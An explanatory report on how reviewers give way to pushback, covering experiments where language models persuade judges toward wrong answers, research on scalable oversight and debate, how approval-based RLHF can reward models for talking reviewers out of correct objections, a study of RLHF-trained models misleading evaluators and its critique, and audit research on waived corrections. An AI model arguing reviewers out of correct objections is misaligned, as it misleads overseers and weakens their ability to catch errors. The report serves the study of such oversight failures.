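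In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used models that could read a text the judges could not see. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent after a debate. Judges also did better with a single adviser than without help, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models.

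A modest difference in reversal rates could explain why accuracy improved here but fell among the COVID-19 judges, who also started at around 60 percent. The COVID-19 judges were so close to their break-even point that a modest change in either rate would have turned their loss into a gain. Weaker arguments for wrong answers would have been enough, and Khan and colleagues observed that their models argued well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones.

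The truth's advantage shrank when the researchers made the advisers more persuasive by having a model write several arguments and keeping the one a judging model was most likely to accept. In tests with AI judges, this selection helped wrong advisers more than right ones, and the judges' accuracy fell, whereas in debates it raised accuracy. Making a single adviser more persuasive can therefore make judges less accurate, even if nobody has trained the adviser to mislead.

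### From an assigned answer to the model's own work

In practice, a model defends an answer it produced itself, not one drawn at random. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) came closer to this situation in one version of their experiment in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, where the adviser chose which answer to defend. The judges, which were AI models weaker than the adviser, did slightly better than with debate when the adviser chose correctly and much worse when it chose wrongly. Letting the model choose its answer therefore did not make its mistakes easier to detect.

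*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 report on experiments with AI judges, separates the effect of a model's answer from the effect of its later defence. A model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. In one condition the judge saw only the problem and the solution, and in another it also read the model's further arguments. The judge endorsed wrong solutions far more often when it read the arguments. Since both conditions included the solution, the increase must come from the arguments. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a reviewer facing pushback, although the reviewer was an AI.

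Random assignment also made the adviser in the COVID-19 experiment wrong half the time, and many current models would do better than that on many tasks. Suppose a model is right on 80 percent of claims, a judge is right on 63 percent, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 claims, they disagree on about 422, and the judge is right on about 126 of those, or 30 percent. If judges reversed their answers at the same rates as in the COVID-19 experiment, pushback would raise their accuracy on the disputed claims from 30 to 67 percent. By the same calculation, an adviser needs to be right only slightly more than 53 percent of the time for pushback to help on average.

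Yet the judge in this example would catch 126 of the model's 200 errors at first, then drop 64 of those correct objections, leaving only 62 errors caught. An organisation that wants the highest average accuracy would accept that trade-off, but for one that employs reviewers mainly to stop serious errors, the harmful reversal rate matters more than the change in accuracy.

The judges in the COVID-19 experiment were also laypeople with nothing at stake, and the claims were about a subject on which many people hold firm opinions. A doctor who reviews a summary of a patient's record knows the field, can open the record, and may have to answer for a mistake. These differences should lower *h*, but the experiment did not measure by how much. It also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so its results do not show how persuasive the models of late 2026 are when they are wrong.

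In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked to a single human or AI adviser. They rated the AI advisers as more persuasive and reliable than the human ones. Arguing for the truth gave human advisers a clearer advantage than it gave AI advisers. Conversation length had no measurable relation to whether the adviser succeeded, so the volume of a model's replies may matter less than the consultants' experience with GPT-4 suggested.

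Human advisers in that experiment were least successful when they argued for a false claim that they believed to be false. If something similar holds for models, a model told to defend a false answer may be less convincing than one defending its own honest mistake, and the COVID-19 experiment would then understate the problem. The experiment also found that a history of helpful advice made AI advisers more persuasive, but not human ones. Each correct output that reviewers approve adds to a good model's track record, so they may be most inclined to give way when they do find an error.

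## Why a model's arguments persuade, and how training on human approval can strengthen them

The judges in the COVID-19 experiment talked only to models, so a determined human adviser might have changed just as many minds. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; also cited as Schoenegger et al.) tested this by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned money for persuading. The model was more persuasive, and its lead was largest when it argued for a wrong answer.

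### A quiz with paid persuaders

In the experiment, 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Of these quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with Claude and 354 chatted with a human persuader. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader the right or the wrong answer to argue for. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

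| | Claude | Human persuader | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader toward the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | |
| Followed the persuader toward the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the right answer | 82.4% | 78.0% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy when the persuader argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | 62.4% | 70.2% |

(The compliance and accuracy figures don't quite match, probably because nobody yet knew how the forecasts would turn out when the persuaders argued about them.)

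Quiz takers who worked alone got about 30 percent of the answers wrong. When Claude argued for the right answer, people made about two fifths fewer errors. When it argued for the wrong one, they got more than a fifth fewer answers right. With human persuaders, the reductions were about a quarter and a ninth. Claude's effect was therefore about 1.6 times as large as the humans' when they argued for right answers, and nearly twice as large when they argued for wrong ones.

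These shares resemble the beneficial and harmful reversal rates, *b* and *h*, but they are net changes, and the quiz takers did not commit to an answer before the chat, so none of them dropped a stated objection. The break-even point is still close to the one from the COVID-19 experiment. To raise accuracy on average, Claude would have had to argue for the right answer in slightly more than 55 percent of cases, compared with about 53 percent in that experiment.

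The researchers ran a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. They recruited no new human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment on trivia and illusions only. DeepSeek was not measurably better at leading people to right answers, but people accepted its wrong answers 34.7 percent of the time, compared with 28.2 percent for the humans' wrong answers. Across all the follow-up's questions, accuracy was 75.3 percent for people working alone, 83.6 percent when DeepSeek argued for the right answer and 57.8 percent when it argued for the wrong one.

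The models' influence faded as the quiz went on, apparently because quiz takers learned that their partner was unreliable. Compliance with Claude began about 13 points higher than compliance with the human persuaders and fell about one point with each question, while the humans' influence stayed level. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Some quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. Compliance with Claude was 72.6 percent before such an experience and 60.5 percent after it. People who know more are more likely to resist, which could explain part of this drop, but the same comparison showed no drop for human persuaders.

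A reviewer at work would learn this more slowly. Claude argued for a wrong answer on about half of the questions, so quiz takers had several chances to catch it in a few minutes. If a model makes a mistake in one of every fifty outputs, its reviewer may go days without seeing a mistake.

### Confident wording or many claims

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with about 14 for the human persuaders. It also used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely" that express total certainty. When Liu and colleagues tested five features of the text together, only maximizers accounted for a significant part of Claude's advantage. But DeepSeek used even more of them and did no better than the humans overall, so confident wording is at best part of the explanation.

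A larger line of research suggests that models are more persuasive when they make more factual claims. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults, who rated their agreement with a policy before and after. They gave the models one of several instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, or supply facts and evidence. The instruction to supply facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

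The claims were often wrong. A fact-checking model with web search, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78 percent under other instructions to 62 percent when it was told to supply facts. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops.

When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. Models that make more claims in a conversation probably run out of solid ones and add weaker ones. A reviewer should therefore expect more errors in a long defence, even if the model was not told to deceive.

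*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human experts. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of humans.

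The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers then made the AI systems reply at the debaters' length and speed, which reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. The AI systems lost their lead over the debaters, who had also received about eight hours of coaching in the meantime. Because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims all at once, the effect of the claims can't be isolated. But across groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims.

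The participants could barely tell when a persuader's facts were wrong. Their sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. They had little reason to look things up. A reviewer can do so, but checking 37 claims at two minutes each would take more than an hour.

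These results also weaken the case that confident wording persuades people, since the AI systems used fewer maximizers than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive. The results help explain why conversation length made no difference in the experiment on consistently wrong assistants. The slowed-down AI systems talked for as many turns as the unrestricted ones but made a third as many claims.

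### Newer models that gain nothing from extra facts

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, reused the 2025 instruction to supply facts and found no overall benefit. In two experiments with 19,145 participants, models argued about the US minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. The second experiment, from November 2025, gave these increases in the share of people who supported the model's side:

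| Model | Plain instruction | Instruction to supply facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

Most of these gaps are small compared with their uncertainty, but GPT-5's is not. GPT-4.1 also became less persuasive under the same instruction in the first experiment.

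Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten kinds of persuasion. Citing sources and numbers had no measurable relation to how much people shifted. Suggesting a concrete action was associated with larger shifts, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain instruction. Open rebuttal was associated with smaller shifts, but perhaps only because models argue more with people who are already resisting.

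Chen and colleagues compared instructions and rated how prominent the evidence was on a five-point scale, while Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims. A recent model may supply plenty of facts without being told to, and telling it to concentrate on them may leave less room for other things it does well. So the newer results cast doubt on a general rule that more evidence makes a model more persuasive, but they don't contradict the finding that a model loses its lead when it has to write as briefly and slowly as a person. When consultants challenged GPT-4, it also gave them statistics and tables, although nobody had requested these or instructed it to argue with facts.

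### Opinions, personal choices and factual checks

People sometimes ignore a model that disagrees with them. *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), a University of Michigan text published by Gadget, describes an experiment in which 482 US adults considered an interpersonal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. Participants made a choice, rated their confidence in it, and then read an AI response that either supported or challenged their reasoning. Supportive responses made people more confident. Challenges did not significantly lower their confidence, but led them to see the AI as more "machine-like" and less able to understand emotions.

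None of the dilemmas had a right answer. No fact from a model could show that someone is mistaken to forgive a partner, and that person knows far more about the relationship than the model does. In a sales report, by contrast, the growth rate is either right or wrong, the reviewer wants to get it right, and the model's argument may include something the reviewer has missed. These are good reasons to consider the argument, but they can also lead the reviewer to accept a wrong one. The Michigan participants read a response to their reasoning, whereas the political experiments used several rounds of conversation. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations moved opinions 41 to 52 percent further than a single written message from the same model.

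Policy questions fall between a personal dilemma and a growth rate, because facts bear on them without settling them. The political experiments show that people will change their minds on such questions, but they can't measure how often a reviewer drops a correct objection, since the researchers had no right answers to score against. The quiz and the COVID-19 experiment are better guides to that. Many reviews involve both questions of fact and questions of judgment. A reviewer might concede a disputed growth rate after a persuasive explanation, yet dismiss the model's claim that the report's tone is too gloomy.

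A reviewer can also approve an output without believing it is right. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both opinions and actions, including whether people signed a real petition. In the second of two experiments, conversations with an AI raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the most effective instructions for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting signatures. Across versions of the conversation, the size of the effect on opinions did not predict the size of the effect on signing.

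The petition results do not transfer directly to reviewers, because the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathised with the cause, while a reviewer with an objection starts out disagreeing with the model. The results are still a reason to record a reviewer's belief and decision separately. If a reviewer approves the sales report while still thinking that 25 percent is correct, something other than better evidence from the model led to the approval, perhaps fatigue or a deadline.

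### How approval becomes a reward

Developers use people's judgments to train models, so a reviewer's concession can affect how later versions argue. The standard method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings.

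If a developer applies this method to exchanges between reviewers and a model, it works as follows:

1. The model produces an output, and the reviewer objects.
2. The model defends the output.
3. The reviewer keeps the objection or approves the output, and the developer records the verdict.
4. Training makes replies like the approved ones more likely.

The training data records whether the reviewer approved the output, but not whether the output was correct. A defence is therefore rewarded whether it explains the reviewer's mistake or talks the reviewer out of a correct objection. If 30 percent of reviewers give in to one wrong defence and 50 percent to another, training favours the second. This can happen without anyone, including the model, intending to mislead.

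The reversal rates from the start of the report show how often such a reward goes to an error. Of the approvals that a model wins by defending itself,

share that reward a wrong output = *ah*/(*ah* + (1 − *a*)*b*)

where *a* is again the share of objections that are correct. In the earlier example with 100 objections, the reviewer dropped 36, of which 21 were correct, so 58 percent of the approvals rewarded an error. In the COVID-19 experiment, the share would have been 71 out of 133, or 53 percent. It exceeds one half exactly when *ah* is greater than (1 − *a*)*b*, which is also the condition under which pushback lowers the reviewer's accuracy. Reviewers who lose accuracy by listening to the model would therefore also be sending it more wrong rewards than right ones.

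A more accurate model is rewarded less often for wrong answers. If the adviser in the COVID-19 experiment had been right on 80 percent of claims, about 22 percent of the approvals it won by arguing would have been for wrong answers. But if a way of arguing, such as piling up claims, works equally well for right and wrong answers, the model would be rewarded for using it with both.

This incentive is limited because, when a reviewer correctly objects and the model can fix the error, a correction will usually win approval more reliably than a defence. Training on approval should favour defending an error mainly when the model cannot find the right answer, or when reviewers give lower ratings to work that needed correcting. If reviewers prefer replies that agree with them, the same training can also teach a model to abandon right answers.

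### A well-known experiment and its correction

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to show that ordinary approval training makes errors harder to catch. They trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether it worked and could run their own tests. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering or computer science students, judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

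For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model based on people's ratings of similar arguments and another based on general ratings of chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
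|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the models' outputs after training, although the models had hardly become more accurate. The evaluators had not become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's work in the programming task. Wen and colleagues reported that the trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

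These figures are no longer safe to rely on. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found major bugs. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task well. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, but their findings undermine the measurement of how strongly normal training has this effect.

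The evaluators saw a finished output, with an argument attached in the reading task, and gave one verdict. None of them objected first and then read a defence, so even if the figures had held up, they would not have measured pushback.

### Rewarding persuasion directly

In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues examined what happens when a developer rewards persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would persuade best.

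With two open models, this selection increased the shift in people's opinions by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A small model that could run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain in persuasion was smaller for commercial models, about 0.6 points on average. Training the open models to imitate successful conversations instead made them more accurate but not measurably more persuasive.

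The experiment shows that optimising for persuasion can lower accuracy even when nobody rewards falsehood. However, it chose among drafts instead of training a model over many rounds, and its reward was for changing political opinions, not for winning a reviewer's approval. A comparison of two commercial GPT-4o releases suggests a larger effect. The March 2025 release moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 release, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so it is unclear whether approval training caused the difference.

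A developer could avoid rewarding wrongful approvals by scoring an exchange only after someone has independently checked the disputed point. Wen and colleagues tried a version of this by rewarding true correctness, and reported that the resulting models misled evaluators far less often. The bugs in their code make that comparison uncertain too, but the reasoning does not depend on it, because a model rewarded according to the checked answer gains nothing by talking a reviewer out of a correct objection. Developers rely on quick human verdicts because careful expert checks are too expensive to run on every training example. They could still exclude approvals that came only after a dispute, or check a sample of them before using the rest.

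## What audit files show about corrections that auditors dropped

The judges and quiz takers in the experiments described so far had little to lose by giving way. Auditors who give way risk a lawsuit or a damaged reputation, yet they also drop many of their objections. Researchers with access to audit files have compared recorded and waived adjustments by size, type of error and client. Some of them write that managers waive adjustments and others that auditors do, but both have to agree to a waiver.

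### How often auditors give way

*The Disposition of Audit-Detected Misstatements* (Braun, 2001) reports that an earlier study, *An Examination of Factors Affecting the Decision to Waive Audit Adjustments* (Wright and Wright, 1997), found that auditors waived about half of all material errors. Braun doesn't define "material" when repeating this figure. Auditors should not give a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material error, so they broke the standards if they themselves considered the errors material. But if the researchers applied a percentage of their own afterwards, the auditors may have had good grounds to think that some of these errors didn't matter.

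Joe, Wright and Wright (2011) found a much lower rate in *The Impact of Client and Misstatement Characteristics*. They examined 458 proposed adjustments from 163 audits that one of the four largest accounting firms carried out in 2002. The auditors waived 24.2 percent of the adjustments, or about 111.

That year was unusual for American auditors. The energy company Enron had collapsed in December 2001 after accounting scandals. Brennan and Gray quote a newspaper report that attributes $92 million of Enron's cuts to its past earnings, for 1997 to 2000, to adjustments that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had recommended but waived because it believed they were immaterial. In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB to oversee and inspect audit firms. An earlier version of the 2002 study, *The Impact of Changes in the Reporting Environment*, describes a "dramatic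 reduction" in waivers from previous research and suggests that auditors and clients had become more cautious.

Scrutiny is a plausible cause of the lower waiver rate, but the evidence for it is a comparison between one firm's files in one year and older studies of other audits. The scandals, the new law and the prospect of inspections also arrived together, so we can't tell from the files which of them mattered. Auditors may also have started proposing only the adjustments they were ready to insist on, which would lower the waiver rate even if they were no less likely to back down when a client argued.

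The two rates also measure different things, which may hide part of the fall. *Are Audit Programs Responsive to Audit Risk?* (Luo, 2011) reviews several studies in which clients corrected large errors more often than small ones. If that was true of Wright and Wright's audits, auditors must have waived more than half of all adjustments, large and small, and the drop to 24 percent was larger than it looks.

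### Waivers in 3,144 inspected audits

Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper (2022), in *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, had access to a much larger collection, the audits that the PCAOB inspected. Dunshee (2020), in *Blockchain & Internal Control*, quotes a summary of their results for 3,144 audits. Auditors detected misstatements in at least 80 percent of the companies' draft accounts. Management corrected all the misstatements only about 12 percent of the time and waived every proposed adjustment about 50 percent of the time.

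It would be easy to conclude that the caution of 2002 had worn off. But 24.2 percent was a share of adjustments, while 50 percent is a share of audits, and both could be true of the same files. Suppose that 100 audits divide as Choudhary and colleagues found, and that audits with only one adjustment are the ones where management waives everything:

| Outcome of the audit | Audits | Adjustments in each | Waived in each | Total adjustments | Total waived |
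|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All waived | 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Some waived | 38 | 8 | 1 | 304 | 38 |
| None waived | 12 | 4 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| All audits | 100 | | | 402 | 88 |

Management waives every adjustment in half of these audits, but only 22 percent of adjustments across all of them. Because the numbers of adjustments are invented, the example shows only that the published figures don't prove a rise, not that the true rate stayed low.

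Most of the waived adjustments were probably not material. In *Audit Partners' Role in Material Misstatement Resolution*, Maksymov, Peecher and colleagues surveyed 462 audit partners, who reported finding material misstatements in about 9 percent of public company audits and 15 percent of private company audits. Both figures are far below the 80 percent of audits with misstatements of any size. But the partners said they waived some material misstatements because of considerations other than the amount.

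The PCAOB selects audits for inspection largely by risk and only partly at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. If it selected the audits in this study the same way, the sample includes a larger share of difficult cases than a random sample would.

### What happened after a waiver

Choudhary and colleagues found that accounts were more likely to contain a material misstatement when clients had waived more adjustments. Eller College of Management's *Audit Research by Eller Accounting Professor Cited by Forbes* (2020) describes waivers as leading to a greater risk of restatement, in which a company has to publish corrected accounts for an earlier year. The study establishes only a correlation. A company with careless bookkeeping may make many small errors, some of which it waives, and also a large one that nobody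 notices until later. In that case, recording the small errors would not have prevented the restatement.

Auditors also worked more hours on audits with waived adjustments, both in the same year and in the next, and charged higher fees the next year. The PCAOB's rules help to explain why. When known uncorrected errors come close to the total that the auditor considers material, the auditor must do more work or see that management corrects enough of them. For example, if the limit is 2 million euros and management leaves 1.6 million in known errors uncorrected, undetected errors of 0.4 million would be enough to make the accounts materially wrong. A waiver therefore doesn't always mean that the auditor has stopped worrying about the error, and some auditors who gave way on an adjustment then checked the rest of the accounts more closely.

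The auditors also proposed more adjustments in the year after a waiver, perhaps because they looked harder or because the old errors turned up again. Joe and colleagues found that auditors were more likely to waive an adjustment they had already proposed in an earlier year, so an error left uncorrected once may be harder to correct later. The repeated error could also be a harmless one that the auditor and the client have learned to ignore.

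In an exploratory analysis, Choudhary and colleagues found that among audits with similar amounts of proposed adjustments, auditors who waived more resigned less often. Giving way may have preserved their relationship with the client. But auditors have less reason to resign when they consider a client's uncorrected errors minor, so the result is also consistent with justified waivers.

The link between waivers and earnings targets is harder to explain innocently. Financial analysts publish forecasts of a company's profit, and managers dislike falling short of them. Choudhary and colleagues found that some waivers helped companies meet or beat the forecast. For example, suppose analysts forecast a profit of 2 euros per share for a company with 10 million shares. Its draft accounts show a profit of 20.1 million euros, or 2.01 per share, and the auditor proposes an adjustment that would lower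 profit by 0.3 million. The error is only 1.5 percent of profit, but correcting it would reduce the result to 1.98 euros per share, below the forecast.

Analysts' forecasts have no bearing on whether an adjustment is right. If auditors gave way only to good arguments, waivers should not depend on the forecast, unless managers near a target also work harder to find good arguments. According to Dunshee, the researchers concluded that many waivers occur because auditors focus on numerical thresholds and neglect qualitative factors. A 1.5 percent error can fall below such a threshold even when it determines whether the company meets its target.

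### Which adjustments auditors let go

The most obvious factor in whether auditors drop a correction is its size, but small errors can add up to a material amount. Braun gave 155 audit partners and managers hypothetical cases and asked which adjustments they would waive. They were more likely to approve materially wrong accounts when several small errors together exceeded the materiality limit than when one large error did. With a limit of 1 million euros, for example, an auditor might reject a single error of 1.25 million but accept five of 250,000. A reviewer can make the same mistake by dropping five minor objections to a model's report that together amount to a serious problem.

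Auditors set one limit for errors in the accounts as a whole and lower limits for individual accounts, such as inventory. Messier and Schmidt (2018) note that auditing standards are ambiguous about whether auditors must ask for a correction when an error falls between the two. They also cite research showing that auditors more readily consider qualitative factors that reduce an error's apparent importance than those that increase it. This would make auditors more likely to waive corrections in close cases.

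Auditors also drop subjective adjustments more easily. Braun expected auditors to waive more adjustments when there was little risk of a lawsuit, and their decisions did depend on how subjective the adjustment was and on the client's financial health. An auditor who lets a disputed estimate through can later defend the decision as a matter of opinion, which is much harder to do with an invoice entered twice.

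Errors can also cancel each other out. Ruhnke and Schmidt (2019), in *The resolution of audit-detected misstatements*, studied files from a large German audit firm and found that offsetting played a key role in what auditors waived. Their sample was broader than most because it included unlisted companies, which also need audits under European Union rules. Suppose a company overstates its customers' debts by 2 million euros and understates its inventory by 1.8 million. Profit is then only 0.2 million too high, and the auditor may accept both errors. The accounts would still misstate how much customers owe, which is why the PCAOB tells auditors to consider each affected account as well as the total. If managers respond to an auditor's corrections by finding new entries that offset them, the PCAOB treats this as a possible sign of bias.

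The earlier version of the 2002 study reported that auditors waived more corrections for clients with strong internal controls (the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch its own errors), especially if those clients were large. An auditor can reasonably assume that such a company has fewer undetected errors left, but a client with a good reputation may also be harder to contradict.

### Whether important clients get their way

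Auditors are paid by the companies they check, but the records show little evidence that they concede more to the clients they most need to keep. Joe and colleagues found more waivers for clients that had been with the audit firm longer, but the waivers did not follow a pattern that favoured those clients. In Braun's cases, the size of the client's fees made no difference.

Some studies even suggest that auditors are stricter with clients that pay them more. Keune and Johnstone (2012), in *Materiality Judgments and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, studied errors from 2003 to 2006 and found that auditors were less likely to let managers waive material errors as audit fees rose. Higher fees also weakened the effect of pressure from analysts. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do Accountants Who Act as Consultants Take Greater Care or Cut Corners?* reports that audit firms took more care over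 the accounts of clients that supplied a large share of their revenue. Its explanation is that a failure at a big client would ruin the firm's reputation.

Luo studied records of 104 manufacturing companies from ten Chinese audit firms. Auditors did not use different procedures for larger clients, but they set lower thresholds for recording errors and requiring corrections at those clients. Luo's initial concern was that auditors would be more lenient with large clients because they depended on them.

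This evidence can't rule out that a client's importance affects an auditor's judgment, because nobody assigned the clients at random. Large companies have better accountants, more outside scrutiny and more shareholders who might sue. They may also have stronger boards. Keune and Johnstone found that audit committees with more financial expertise were less likely to allow waivers of material errors. But in Keune and Johnstone (2015), *Audit Committee Incentives and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, committees with more short-term stock options were more likely to let managers waive corrections that would have made the company miss its forecast. A high fee may also just mean that the auditor spent more hours on the work. Experiments can separate these explanations by changing the pressure while keeping the accounts the same.

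Luo cites a finding by Gibbins and colleagues that corrections depended on how important the client was to the individual auditor, not to the audit firm. A company that brings in 1 percent of a firm's fees might bring in a third of one partner's, so a study that measures importance for the whole firm could miss the pressure on that partner.

### Objections that never reach the file

Auditors don't record everything they question. They can leave out clearly trivial errors, and the PCAOB lets them set the amount below which an error counts as trivial. They also don't normally list a disagreement over an estimate that falls within the reasonable range. An auditor who thinks customers will fail to pay 5.5 million euros may hear management's case for 4.5 million, decide that anything from 4.5 to 6 million is reasonable, and propose no correction. The file then lists no waived adjustment, although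 the auditor may have widened the range because of management's argument.

The limits depend on the auditor's judgment. *Auditors’ Quantitative Materiality Judgments*, a study of the amounts that audit firms reported to the PCAOB, found that auditors who set looser limits worked fewer hours and proposed smaller adjustments. In extreme cases, their clients also restated their accounts more often. An auditor who sets loose limits can therefore propose few adjustments and waive few of them.

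Two auditors can each raise ten concerns with management and drop five, yet have files that show different waiver rates. If one writes down all ten, the file shows a rate of 50 percent. If the other drops four during meetings, writes down the other six and then waives one, the rate is 17 percent. The second file looks better only because the auditor dropped most of the concerns before writing them down. A saved conversation with an AI model would include objections that the reviewer dropped midway, so an organisation could count concessions more completely than audit researchers can.

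### Telling a justified waiver from an unjustified one

A waiver rate by itself reveals little about accuracy. With *a*, *h* and *b* as in the accuracy formula from the start of the report,

waiver rate = *ah* + (1 − *a*)*b*

Researchers observe only the left side. Suppose that 70 percent of two auditors' objections are correct:

| | Selective auditor | Indiscriminate auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objections dropped (*h*) | 6% | 24% |
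| Mistaken objections dropped (*b*) | 66% | 24% |
| Waiver rate | 24% | 24% |
| Correct final judgments | 86% | 60% |

Both auditors match the waiver rate from 2002, but one has learned from management's explanations and the other has done no better than choosing at random. The lower rate in 2002 therefore doesn't prove that auditors had become more accurate, since they may have kept more correct objections, more mistaken ones, or both. The formula also counts every waiver as a change of mind, but an auditor may waive a small error while still certain that it is an error.

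Later events can help sort the cases, as a change in US rules showed. In 2006 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, issued Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108 on errors that build up over time. If a company understates a debt by $0.3 million more each year, then after five years the latest year's profit is wrong by $0.3 million, but the debt is wrong by $1.5 million. Some companies and auditors had looked only at the yearly amount and waived the correction each time. The bulletin required them to consider both amounts, and many companies had to disclose old errors.

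*Investors' Response to Revelations of Prior Uncorrected Misstatements* found that investors reacted negatively to these disclosures, and that their reaction was related to whether the current auditor had originally waived the error and to how important the client was. The guidance in force at the time had allowed the waivers, but investors still seem to have taken them as a sign of a poor audit, perhaps because a waiver that follows the rules can leave readers with a wrong figure.

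Even these disclosures are an imperfect record of the errors auditors had waived. Keune and Johnstone (2009), in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108 Disclosures*, found that many companies used the bulletin to correct newly discovered errors, which no auditor had waived, and so avoided restating earlier accounts. The most common corrections concerned short-term debts, deferred taxes, revenue and leases.

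### Differences between individual auditors

Two auditors with the same client and evidence might respond differently to pushback. In *The Role of Auditor Narcissism in Auditor-Client Negotiations*, Church, Dai and colleagues looked for such differences in China, where auditors sign their reports by hand. Earlier research had linked large signatures to narcissism, a personality trait that includes a sense of superiority and a strong drive to win. Church and colleagues measured the area per character of each signature in 429 annual audits of 281 companies from 2007 to 2013.

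They had no list of waived adjustments, so they used two indirect measures. The first was the number of days between the end of the financial year and the audit report, since long disputes delay the report. The second was the company's discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that the company has not yet received or paid in cash, such as expected losses on unpaid bills. Discretionary accruals are the part of these that a statistical model cannot explain from the company's ordinary business, and researchers treat them as a rough sign of how freely managers have used their judgment.

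Two auditors sign each report, one who directs the work and a more senior one who has the final say. In the regression, a senior auditor's signature that was one standard deviation larger was associated with a report that took about two days longer (the average was 91 days) and discretionary accruals that were about 13 percent smaller. The size of the other auditor's signature had no reliable relation to either measure. Senior auditors with large signatures therefore seem to have argued longer and conceded less.

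The evidence is indirect at every step. Church and colleagues gave 52 students a narcissism questionnaire and found a correlation of only 0.27 between signature size and score. Companies and auditors also choose each other, so cautious companies may have ended up with more assertive auditors. Smaller accruals are not always more accurate, because an auditor who refuses to back down will hold on to mistaken objections as well as correct ones.

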